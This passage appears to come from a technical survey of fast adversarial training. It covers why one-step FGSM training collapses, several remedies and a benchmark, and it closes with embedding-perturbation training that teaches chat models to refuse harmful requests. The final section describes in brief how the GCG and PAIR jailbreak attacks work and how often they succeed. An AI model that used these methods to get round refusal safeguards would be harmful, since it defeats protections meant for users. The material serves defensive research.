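With the recommended step of 1.25ε, the expression is 0.789ε² and the perturbation's length is about 0.89ε√n. Plain FGSM has a length of ε√n, so the random start shortens the perturbation by about a ninth. With a step of 2ε, the expression equals ε², so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation, and training collapsed at this step size.

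A shorter perturbation helps because the remainder R, the part of the rise in loss that FGSM's linear approximation misses, grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion set some features of a perturbation to zero, left the others at the limit, and confirmed on trained networks that this reduced the error.

If length is what matters, then plain FGSM with a slightly smaller step should work as well as a random start. At a budget of 8/255, the equivalent step is about 7/255. The two methods did perform almost equally, with early stopping in every run:

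| Training attack | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|
| FGSM, step of 8/255 | 36.4% |
| FGSM, step of 7/255 | 45.4% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 45.6% |

Randomness was therefore unnecessary for good results at this budget, and it had little effect at larger ones. In their experiments, the random start raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was already zero. At 16/255 with early stopping, random-start training reached 22.24% and PGD training 30.65%. Without early stopping, they reached 0.00% and 33.24%. So the claim that one-step training matches PGD training came from a budget close to the largest at which one-step training works.

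### Penalties on masking

Before researchers revived the random start, Vivek, Baburaj and Venkatesh Babu (2019) tried to prevent gradient masking by adding a penalty to the loss. Their penalty, described in *Regularizer to Mitigate Gradient Masking Effect During Single-Step Adversarial Training*, is the squared distance between the network's logits on an FGSM example and on an R+FGSM example of the same image. When the gradient near the image is misleading, the two attacks tend to end at very different points, and the penalty rises.

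Vivek and Babu later compared this with two other penalties. One replaces the R+FGSM example with a multi-step example, but computes it for only one image in each batch to save time. The other computes the average FGSM loss at a small and a large step size and adds

λ · max(0, L_small − τ L_large)

to the training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and τ is a number below 1. The loss on FGSM examples should rise with the step size, and the penalty applies when it does not rise enough. The table gives their results for a wide network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under PGD with 20 steps.

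| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Half clean, half FGSM | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with a multi-step comparison | 84.7% | 46.8% |
| FGSM with an R+FGSM comparison | 83.5% | 49.1% |
| FGSM with a penalty on the loss curve | 81.0% | 40.1% |
| PGD | 86.3% | 47.9% |

The gain from the multi-step comparison came from the penalty itself. On MNIST, training with one multi-step example per batch gave 88.8% accuracy under 100-step PGD with the penalty and 1% without it. Without the penalty, at least 40% of each batch had to be multi-step examples. Two of the penalties resemble logit pairing, which turned out to mask gradients, so testing them with PGD alone gives weaker evidence than AutoAttack would. Vivek and Babu did check that accuracy levelled off as PGD took more steps.

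### Gradient alignment and GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion penalised masking in terms of the gradient itself. They defined gradient alignment as the average, over images and random points in the box, of

cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) )

where η is uniformly random between −ε and ε in every feature. The cosine is 1 if the gradients at the image and the random point have the same direction, and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the loss is linear throughout the box, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the true worst case. In the run that collapsed around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

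High alignment at the start explains why one-step training works at first. The two researchers proved that a very wide one-layer convolutional network with random initial weights has an alignment of at least 0.5. Their deep network started at 0.85. Training can then destroy the alignment, even in a tiny network. A one-layer network with four filters collapsed at 10/255 after one filter became an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

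GradAlign adds the missing alignment to the loss on the FGSM example x′:

L(x′) + λ [ 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) ]

GradAlign can tell the one-dimensional network with a bent loss from the robust network with a straight loss, which neither FGSM training nor the CURE penalty could do. On the bent network, the slope at a random point has the opposite sign to the slope at the input 45% of the time, which gives a cosine of −1. The average cosine is therefore 0.1 and the GradAlign penalty is 0.9λ, while the penalty for the straight network is zero. Comparing gradients at a random point lets GradAlign detect a bend that the FGSM direction misses, though it may still miss a bend that takes up very little of the box.

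On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, GradAlign reached 47.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.1% for random-start training and 50.0% for ten-step PGD training. At 16/255, it prevented the collapse and reached 28.9%, compared with 33.2% for ten-step PGD training. Under AutoAttack, GradAlign's accuracy was lower, at 44.5% for 8/255 and 20.6% for 16/255. The random-start network's accuracy at 8/255 also fell, to 42.8%, so there was no sign that GradAlign was masking gradients.

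Other gradient penalties can also prevent a collapse when combined with FGSM training. At 8/255, CURE reached 47.3% and a penalty on the gradient's length reached 46.7%. At 16/255 the differences were larger, with 25.4% for CURE and an unstable 13.6% for the length penalty. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say GradAlign does better because it depends only on the gradient's direction. When they trained with the GradAlign penalty but without FGSM examples, the network gained little robustness, so the penalty cannot replace the attack.

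GradAlign makes training about three times as slow as FGSM alone because, like other penalties on the input gradient, it requires a second backpropagation through the gradient itself (double backpropagation). Two-step PGD training needs only three gradient computations per image, compared with two for FGSM, and at 8/255 it reached 48.4%, slightly more than GradAlign. GradAlign is therefore most useful at larger budgets, where two-step training can also collapse.

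### N-FGSM: more noise and no clipping

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a way to prevent the collapse in their experiments without that extra time. Earlier methods treated the random start as part of the attack, so the noise and the gradient step had to share one budget. When a feature starts close to the limit, clipping removes much of the gradient step. de Jorge and colleagues treated the noise instead as a change to the training image, and attacked the noisy image:

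x₁ = x + η, with every feature of η uniformly random between −2ε and 2ε

x′ = x₁ + ε · sign(∇L(x₁))

This method, called N-FGSM, leaves out the clipping, so a feature can move up to 3ε from its original value during training. Test attacks stay within the ordinary budget of ε.

Their results conflict with the argument from shorter perturbations. The root-mean-square length of an N-FGSM perturbation is ε√n × √(7/3), or about 1.53 times that of FGSM, but training does not collapse. The argument also fails if the perturbation is measured from the noisy image, where the attack computes its gradient, because the step from there is exactly as long as FGSM's. Shortening the perturbation may delay a collapse, but there must be other ways to delay one.

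The noise has to increase with the gradient step. At ε = 8/255, noise of up to ε with a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% accuracy under PGD, but increasing the step to 1.5ε with the same noise reduced accuracy to zero. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss around each image, and their plots of the loss after N-FGSM training have no sharp peaks. Their explanation is plausible because training with noise penalises curvature, and doubling the range of the noise quadruples that penalty.

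The comparison trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with each method and tested it at the perturbation budget used in training. Relative compute is based on the number of gradient computations, except for GradAlign, where it is the measured slowdown.

| Training | Relative cost | 6/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random start | 1 | 54.9% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
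| N-FGSM | 1 | 56.6% | 48.1% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| GradAlign | 3 | 56.3% | 48.1% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 1.5 | 57.4% | 49.6% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 5.5 | 58.9% | 51.3% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign at every budget in the table with a third of the computation. Their accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255 were also close, at 44.4% and 44.1%. Ten-step PGD training did better than both at every budget, and its lead over N-FGSM grew from 2.2 points at 6/255 to 4.6 at 16/255. Two-step PGD has a low average at 16/255 because of runs that collapsed, so catastrophic overfitting can also occur in two-step training.

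Plain FGSM training at 6/255 reached 54.0% accuracy under AutoAttack without early stopping or a remedy for collapse, within 0.1 percentage points of GradAlign. The perturbation size at which training collapses also depends on the architecture. With VGG-16, an older design without residual connections, plain FGSM training still reached 44.0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and collapsed only at 10/255.

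Neither remedy works everywhere with its default settings. On a longer training schedule, GradAlign's usual strength of λ = 0.2 failed to prevent a collapse at 8/255, and de Jorge and colleagues had to raise it to about 0.63. With a wide network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they found no competitive setting for GradAlign at budgets of 6/255 or more. With the wide network, N-FGSM needed noise of up to 4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and a smaller step on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255.

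Long training also leads to a separate problem, robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but gradually less robust on new ones. Over a longer run, N-FGSM's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 peaked at 48.5% and ended at 36.6%, even though the network never collapsed. PGD training has the same problem. Preventing catastrophic overfitting, which is sudden, does not prevent this gradual decline.

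Results for random starts on ImageNet conflict. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training reached 20.6% accuracy under PGD, while random-start training collapsed to 0.1%. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse, with 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.5% for the random start. N-FGSM reached 17.1%, but with a gradient step of only 4/255 and a different learning-rate schedule. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the computing time to repeat their runs with other seeds, and de Jorge and colleagues omitted the gradual increase in image size used in the earlier experiments. Either chance or the training schedule could therefore explain the reversal.

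## 2023 to 2026: what causes the collapse, and how one-step training compares

By 2022 researchers could often prevent catastrophic overfitting, but neither the diversity of the perturbations nor their length had explained what started it. Researchers have since looked for the cause in the training data, the perturbations and the network's weights. A 2026 benchmark compared more than twenty training methods under the same conditions.

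### Easy features in the data

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tried to cause a collapse where none would normally occur. They gave each CIFAR-10 class y a coarse pattern v(y), made up only of the values +1 and −1, and added it to every image of that class:

x̃ = x + β v(y)

Here β is the strength of the pattern. An attacker with a budget of ε can erase the pattern completely by adding −βv(y) if β is no larger than ε. If β is much larger than ε, the pattern survives any attack and is enough for robust classification.

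Plain FGSM training on the original images did not collapse at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255. It did collapse when the strength β of the added patterns was close to the budget ε, and robust accuracy fell to zero. Much weaker patterns had little effect, and much stronger ones made the network highly robust. Since only the data changed, this is good evidence that an easy feature can cause a collapse. The collapse also occurred with other datasets and with a larger network.

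Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested which features networks trained with β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255 used, by showing them images without a pattern and images with another class's pattern. A PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the original image, while a network with ordinary training used only the pattern. The FGSM-trained network used both until it collapsed around epoch 8, and then only the pattern. The researchers concluded that a collapse is a shortcut that lets a network reach high accuracy with easy features instead of learning more complex robust ones. Ordinary photographs have no added patterns, so the experiment doesn't show which of their features, if any, provide the shortcut at 8/255.

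### A label in the perturbation

The easy feature may also come from the attack. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and a network can learn to recover the label from that perturbation, an effect already known as label leaking. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested collapsed networks for this by giving each image a random label, running FGSM as if that label were true, and counting how often the network predicted it.

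With ten classes, a network that ignored the perturbation would match the random label about 10% of the time. If FGSM worked as intended, the network would match it less often, because the attack makes that label less likely. The collapsed networks matched it up to about 40% of the time after training at 8/255, and more than 90% after training at 16/255. He and colleagues call this self-fitting, because the network learns to recognise information that its own gradient has put into the image.

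One collapsed network classified 75.9% of clean images correctly but 99.3% of FGSM images, so the perturbation made the images easier for it to classify. Gradient masking alone would have made the perturbation harmless, leaving accuracy near 75.9%.

Much of this recognition depended on one of the 64 filters in the first layer. When He and colleagues removed that filter, whose output varied the most, accuracy on FGSM images fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by 0.4 points. Doing the same to a network that had not collapsed lowered FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points. Removing the filter did not by itself restore robustness to PGD, but with further training the network became robust again for some epochs.

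Two observations suggest that label information is not the whole cause. The match with random labels kept rising after the collapse, so some of the label reading may result from the collapse. The ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2017 had learned to mask its gradient even though its training attack did not use the true label.

### The perturbation as a backdoor trigger

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, from April 2026, compares the collapse to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the trained network gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. The paper proposes that one-step perturbations come to contain a weak trigger for each class.

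To test this, its authors kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a term to the training loss that rewards perturbations for differing from their class average. At a budget of 16/255, random-start training on CIFAR-10 ended with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack without the term and 14.76% with it. The term also prevented the collapse on CIFAR-100, with a second network design, and with another one-step method.

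Other measurements in the paper fit the trigger explanation less well. Before the collapse, perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart. Afterwards they overlapped almost completely, although a strong trigger for each class should have kept them distinct. Building on a proposal by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, the authors take the overlap as a sign that a separate pathway for perturbations has come to dominate the gradient. They also concede that the triggers made up only a small part of the perturbations for one of the two methods they studied. The extra term may have stabilised training for some other reason.

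Two treatments borrowed from research on backdoors had some success. One epoch of training on clean images reversed the collapse, but it tended to recur when one-step training continued. A penalty on weights far from their layer's average prevented the collapse in all three runs and gave 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. Ordinary L2 regularisation, which penalises all large weights, did not keep the network robust. This is some evidence that a few unusual weights matter more than overall weight size.

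### Fewer features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, looked at which features a collapsed network stops using. They argue that adversarial training first learns features shared between classes and later discards them. A wheel, for example, helps to distinguish a car or a truck from a frog, but not a car from a truck. Because a wheel raises the score for "truck" even when the label is "car", ignoring wheels can lower the loss further once it is already low.

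Their measure is based on how much each feature in the network's last layer contributes to a class's score on adversarial images. They compute the cosine between these contributions for every pair of classes and add up the positive values. In PGD training at 8/255, the total was 25.6 when the network was most robust and 9.0 at the end of training, after robust overfitting had gradually reduced its robustness. In one-step training, the total fell to 2.1 after the collapse.

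This is a correlation, and networks with ordinary training also have low totals, so a low value may simply accompany a lack of robustness. The explanation also fits a gradual decline better than a sudden one. Wei and colleagues expect softened labels, which give the wrong classes some probability, to preserve shared features. But softening does not reliably prevent a collapse, since the plain FGSM runs in the weight-drift study collapsed despite fairly strong label smoothing of 0.4.

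### Drift of the weights

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026), Chao Pan examines how the weights change during a collapse and why training does not reverse the change. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, and the network collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with each of three random seeds.

Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights and also a running average of them:

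w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

This average mostly reflects the last 2,000 or so batches, about five epochs, so it changes slowly. Between the last robust checkpoint and the next one, 100 batches later, the current weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose by seven points. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and the stronger PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the two no longer pointed in similar directions. The averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44% to 46% under PGD throughout, with a cosine of at least 0.75. To measure this, Pan had to recompute the batch normalisation statistics, because the averaged network otherwise performed no better than chance.

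Pan then examined the straight path between the averaged weights and the current ones:

w(t) = w̄ + t (w − w̄), for t from 0 to 1

At each point on the path, Pan recomputed the training attack and measured the training loss and the accuracy under PGD. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level on all 12 paths. On the six paths that ended at collapsed weights, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy. The steepest fall began around t = 0.6 to 0.8. The training loss at the collapsed end was no lower than elsewhere.

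Gradient descent follows the slope of the training loss, so if the loss is almost flat along this path, it does little to move the weights back once they have moved towards the collapsed end. Random variation between batches can then carry them further. Pan calls such a direction "blind" and supports the argument with three informal propositions rather than proofs.

The path may be less flat than 7.5% suggests. With label smoothing of 0.4 and ten classes, the loss cannot fall below about 1.4, and assigning equal probability to every class gives 2.3. If Pan's measurements include the smoothing, a change of 7.5% is more than a tenth of that range. Flatness also explains only why the weights fail to return, not why they leave in the first place.

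### Resetting to the averaged weights

Since the averaged weights stay robust for longer, Pan proposed using them to undo a collapse. After each epoch, the procedure measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, the averaged weights replace the current ones. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, with no more than five in a run.

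The threshold is based on observed drops in accuracy. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell by more than 6.5 points, while in the first abnormal epoch of every collapse it fell by at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of eight points caught the collapse in time, and the network finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. A threshold of ten delayed the reset by one epoch, when the average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

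The reset cannot fix plain FGSM training. According to Pan, the weights there keep moving in a consistent direction rather than at random, and their average eventually follows. Each reset returns the network to somewhat worse weights, and training then moves them in the same direction again. Without a limit on resets, the procedure reset one run 68 times in 100 epochs. With the limit, plain FGSM reached 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as its best averaged checkpoint.

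Pan therefore combined the reset with a different one-step method. Its classification loss uses only clean images, and two penalties discourage differences between the network's logits on an image and on its perturbed copy. One penalty applies to each image separately, and the other to the whole batch. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none collapsed with them, and the runs with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Similar penalties masked gradients in logit pairing, but here the gradient-free part of AutoAttack found no adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed.

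The evidence for the reset itself is thinner than "none out of four" suggests:

- The procedure reset the weights in only one of the four runs. A control that reset the same run at a fixed epoch worked almost as well, which supports the idea that the averaged weights made the difference.
- Another seed collapsed without the procedure and survived with it, but no reset took place, so the reset cannot have saved it. Pan notes that adding measurements to a run changes its random numbers and thereby which seeds collapse.
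- In one run the collapse was invisible on the validation images. Accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed at 59.2% there, while accuracy under 50-step PGD on the test images fell to 25.6%. The procedure would not have detected this.
- Four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Pan's main runs needed no resets, so their good results come from the training loss, whose weights Pan had tuned for each dataset.

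### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations concern different parts of the same event. Easy features in the data could make training more likely to reach a non-robust solution. The label-information and backdoor-trigger explanations are closely related, and both describe what the network then recognises in a perturbation. The loss of shared features describes what the network stops using, and the flat path explains why training does not return the network to a robust solution.

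They differ on what moves the weights. Random variation does not seem to be enough. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues caused collapses by changing only the images, whereas a collapse from random variation should depend mainly on the noise in training and hardly at all on the images. Pan also describes the drift in plain FGSM training as having a persistent direction. A shortcut could explain what pushes the weights, which the drift account does not. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) also found signs of a slow build-up. Early in random-start training, most perturbed images had a loss between 1 and 3.5, and the number with a loss below 0.5 grew gradually until the collapse. A method that did not collapse showed a different trend.

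Their findings about where in the network the change lies also seem to conflict, but both can hold. When He and colleagues removed one filter, the network stopped recognising FGSM perturbations, but its robustness did not return. Pan took the 20% of weight arrays that had changed most and restored their earlier values, and accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Recognition of the perturbation may depend on a few weights, while the loss of robustness is spread across many.

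Running the random-label test every 25 batches would help separate cause from effect. Reading the label could be a cause of the collapse if the network starts to match random labels before its accuracy under PGD falls, but is a consequence if the match comes later. A second test would train with a one-step attack that does not use the true label, at budgets where FGSM training collapses. If that training also collapsed, leaked labels would not be necessary for collapse. To test the drift account, one could vary the training noise, for instance through batch size, while keeping the images and the attack the same.

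### The FastAT benchmark

Papers on one-step training have used different networks, schedules and data, which makes their results hard to compare. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) therefore reimplements more than twenty methods in one codebase. On CIFAR-10, it trains a ResNet-18 with each method for 100 epochs at 8/255, using the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and data augmentation, and no extra or synthetic images. After training, it keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images. Each result is the mean of three runs. The table gives a selection of the results, with the standard deviation between runs.

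| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 33 |
| Random-start FGSM | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 94 |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 49 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 43 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 49 |
| PGD, without weight averaging | 85.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 116 |
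| PGD, with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 |

NuAT adds a penalty on how the logits of a whole batch change under attack, an idea that Pan later reused.

The one-step methods in the benchmark all use weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with PGD training that also uses it, in the last row. NuAT is 0.4 points behind that version and takes about 42% as long. Averaging alone adds 6.2 points to PGD training, so NuAT is almost six points ahead of PGD training without averaging.

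NuAT's result did not hold on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 14.41% under AutoAttack, while LIET reached 26.64% and PGD training with averaging reached 26.90%. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET scored 19.88% and PGD training 19.77%. The best one-step methods can therefore match PGD training on small networks at this budget. The benchmark did not test larger budgets, where one-step training has had the most trouble.

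Plain FGSM training scores 37.28% because the benchmark picks each run's best checkpoint, using a PGD test on validation images, instead of scoring the final model. A run that collapses around epoch 20 still has robust checkpoints from before the collapse. Weight averaging helps too, because the averaged weights stay robust for longer. The low clean accuracy of 69.17% also points to an early checkpoint. Wong and colleagues obtained similar figures in 2020 by stopping FGSM training early.

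Choosing checkpoints by their accuracy under PGD can also select a model that isn't robust. ELLE's results are consistent with two runs near 47% accuracy under AutoAttack and one near 3%. By the same calculation, the weakest run would have had about 37% under 50-step PGD. Gradient masking probably raised that checkpoint's PGD accuracy enough for it to be chosen.

Pan is an author of the benchmark, LIET and the drift study, and the drift study's comparisons use the benchmark's published results. The code is public, so others can check the figures.

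### What the newest repairs control

ELLE, introduced in 2024, encourages the loss to be nearly linear around each image, as GradAlign does, but training with it took about half as long in the benchmark. The failed run suggests that its penalty does not always keep the loss linear enough. In other tests, *SORA* found that ELLE stayed robust on a difficult medical dataset, though it used considerably more time or memory than the fastest methods.

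Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced label information elimination training (LIET) in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*. The method controls the label information in the perturbation. They found that after a collapse, the label information in some images' perturbations can carry over to other images, much like a backdoor trigger, which works on any image. LIET's steady results on all three benchmark datasets are consistent with label information contributing to the collapse, but do not prove it.

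SORA uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how long the attack's step should be, because a fixed step can jump over the point where the loss is highest. The SORA paper reports that a collapsed network does well at some FGSM step sizes and badly at others, which it calls epsilon overfitting. One network trained at 8/255 had high accuracy at a step of 6/255 and low accuracy at 2/255.

Suppose that g is the gradient before a step of size a, s is the vector of its signs and g′ is the gradient after the step. If the loss is quadratic and bends downwards in that direction, the step that maximises it is

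a / (1 − s·g′ / ‖g‖₁)

The one-feature loss from the background section rises by δ − δ². Its slope is 1 at the start and −1 after a full step of 1, so the formula gives a step of 1 / (1 + 1) = ½, which is where the loss peaks. If the gradient does not shrink along the way, the loss is not bending downwards, and SORA takes its maximum step of 2ε.

The second gradient requires almost no extra computation, because the weight update already backpropagates through the perturbed image. SORA uses this gradient for the next batch instead of the current one and smooths the estimate over many batches. SORA also replaces *a* in the numerator with a small constant and varies the step at random from feature to feature. The step size is therefore approximate, and its maximum is the same for every image in a batch.

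On CIFAR-10, *SORA* almost always used the maximum step, so adapting the step size made little difference, but it mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images. At 8/255 on PathMNIST, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM and 0.42% for plain FGSM. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the figures were 18.56% for SORA, 15.52% for N-FGSM and 0.00% for plain FGSM. Removing the adaptive step size reduced SORA's PathMNIST accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random variation between features reduced it only to 45.35%. SORA used the same settings on every dataset, and the competing methods used the best single configuration from earlier papers. A wider search found no settings for the competing methods it covered that worked well on both PathMNIST and datasets such as CIFAR-10.

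A fall in the cosine between the same two gradients can also be an early sign of collapse. In one FGSM run, the cosine began to fall about 50 batches before a visible gap opened between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD. The cosine that Pan tracked gives a similar early sign, but computing it requires a separate PGD attack.

### The share of clean loss

The original FGSM-regularised loss gives the clean image a weight of α, while most recent one-step methods train only on perturbed images or add a different kind of penalty. No study seems to have varied α systematically while checking for catastrophic overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of perturbed images per batch in 2016, but they reported accuracy under a one-step attack, which cannot reveal a collapse. Training on half clean and half FGSM images does not prevent a collapse, since the network that Vivek and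 Babu trained this way ended with 0.0% accuracy under PGD.

The closest recent test is a single CIFAR-100 run in the drift study. Pan's method normally applies the classification loss only to clean images. In this run, Pan mixed in the classification loss on perturbed images, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 26.06%, compared with an average of 26.10% for four runs without that addition. The run used one seed, one mixture and two other penalties in the loss, so it is weak evidence of how α affects plain FGSM training.

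Two other papers changed related quantities, but neither isolated the effect of α. Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training Against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, studied attacks that can change only a limited number of features, but can change each one a lot. They found the loss even more uneven than under the usual budget, and overcame the collapse by combining softened labels with a loss that trades clean accuracy against robustness. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) varied the strength of the perturbation and of the training signal according to the network's confidence on each image. A direct test of α would be to train the same network at several values of α, with several seeds each, and record when each run collapses.

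## 2016 to 2026: clean-plus-perturbed losses in language models

Most recent one-step methods for images train without the clean loss, but adversarial training of language models usually keeps a clean term. The perturbed term needed more adaptation, because FGSM adds a small amount to every input feature, which cannot be done to text.

### Why text needs a different perturbation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. One can write each token as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that token's position and a 0 everywhere else. Adding 0.01 to every entry gives a vector that doesn't match any token. Changing one token into another requires moving the 1 to a different position, which is a large change.

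An alternative is to search over whole words. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that a sentence of m words, each with n substitutes, has (n + 1)ᵐ versions. With 20 words and 10 substitutes each, that is about 7 × 10²⁰. Practical attacks use shortcuts, but even these take a lot of computation to repeat throughout training.

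A language model's first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a learned list of real numbers. An embedding can change by any amount, so an attack can use the gradient of the loss to perturb it, as FGSM does with pixels. But the perturbed embedding generally matches no token, so no one could enter it as text.

### The 2016 text classifier

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied the 2014 objective to embeddings. If s contains the embeddings of a whole text and y is its label, the loss is

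−log p(y | s) − log p(y | s + r), where r = −ε g / ‖g‖₂ and g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s)

Apart from a factor of two, this is the FGSM-regularised loss with α = 0.5, using a one-step attack in which ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

A network could make the perturbation r harmless by learning very large embeddings, much as the hidden activations had grown in the 2014 experiments. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance.

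"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" used adversarial training to lower test error. Its baseline misclassified 7.39% of the 25,000 test reviews in IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Virtual adversarial training reduced this to 5.91%, or 370 fewer mistakes, which equalled the best earlier result. This variant penalises changes in the predicted probabilities, as TRADES later did, so it can also learn from unlabelled reviews. Adversarial training that used the labels also beat the baseline, and random noise helped less than either method.

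Miyato and colleagues stated that their method, which perturbs word embeddings, was not a defence, since an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. Altinisik and colleagues later found that perturbing embeddings in sentiment classifiers mainly improved accuracy on new text, while training on altered text gave better robustness.

### Teaching chat models to refuse

In 2024 researchers turned embedding perturbations into a defence after all. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can often find a wording that gets an answer anyway. An earlier method, R2D2, trained a model on such wordings, and finding them took an enormous amount of computation. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed the embeddings of harmful requests instead. Their continuous adversarial training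 (CAT) minimises

−½ log p(refusal | x + δ) + ½ log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(good answer | u)

where x is a harmful request, δ is the perturbation of its embeddings and u is an ordinary request. The first two terms make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The third keeps the model useful, because models trained without it tend to refuse everything. Cut-offs stop the first two terms from dominating, and training uses seven ordinary requests for every harmful one.

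The attack takes ten gradient steps towards the harmful answer. Its budget caps the Euclidean size of the change to each token's embedding at a fraction of the average embedding's size. That fraction is 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. For Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini, the paper gives 0.1 in one place and 0.3 in another.

In the 2014 loss, both terms used the same image. Here they use different requests, so the loss doesn't directly penalise refusing a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. Perturbed embeddings also appear only in examples where the model should refuse, so in principle it could learn to refuse whenever the embeddings are unusual. This shortcut, which is similar to label leaking, would give no protection against attacks written in real text.

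A second method, CAPO, measures the probabilities relative to those of the original model and needs no ordinary requests. The table shows how often two attacks that use real text, GCG and PAIR, succeeded on 40 harmful requests. GCG automatically searches for text to append to the request, and PAIR uses another language model to reword it. The last column gives the share of 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered.

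| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma-2B | Original | 70% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
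| Llama-2-7B | Original | 42.5% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 95% |

Robustness to embedding perturbations carried over to GCG on every model. It carried over less well to PAIR. CAT hardly changed PAIR's success rate on Mistral-7B and did not change it at all on Phi-3-mini. The tests used so few requests that even a measured success rate of zero is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 9%.

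The gains in robustness came from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini with CAPO's loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on one model and rose by 2.5 points on the other. The gains under GCG also suggest that the shortcut is not the main explanation, because GCG attacks with real text, which contains no perturbed embeddings for a model to detect. CAT needed a total of 234,000 passes through the model, compared with about 166 million for R2D2.

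### Perturbing hidden states

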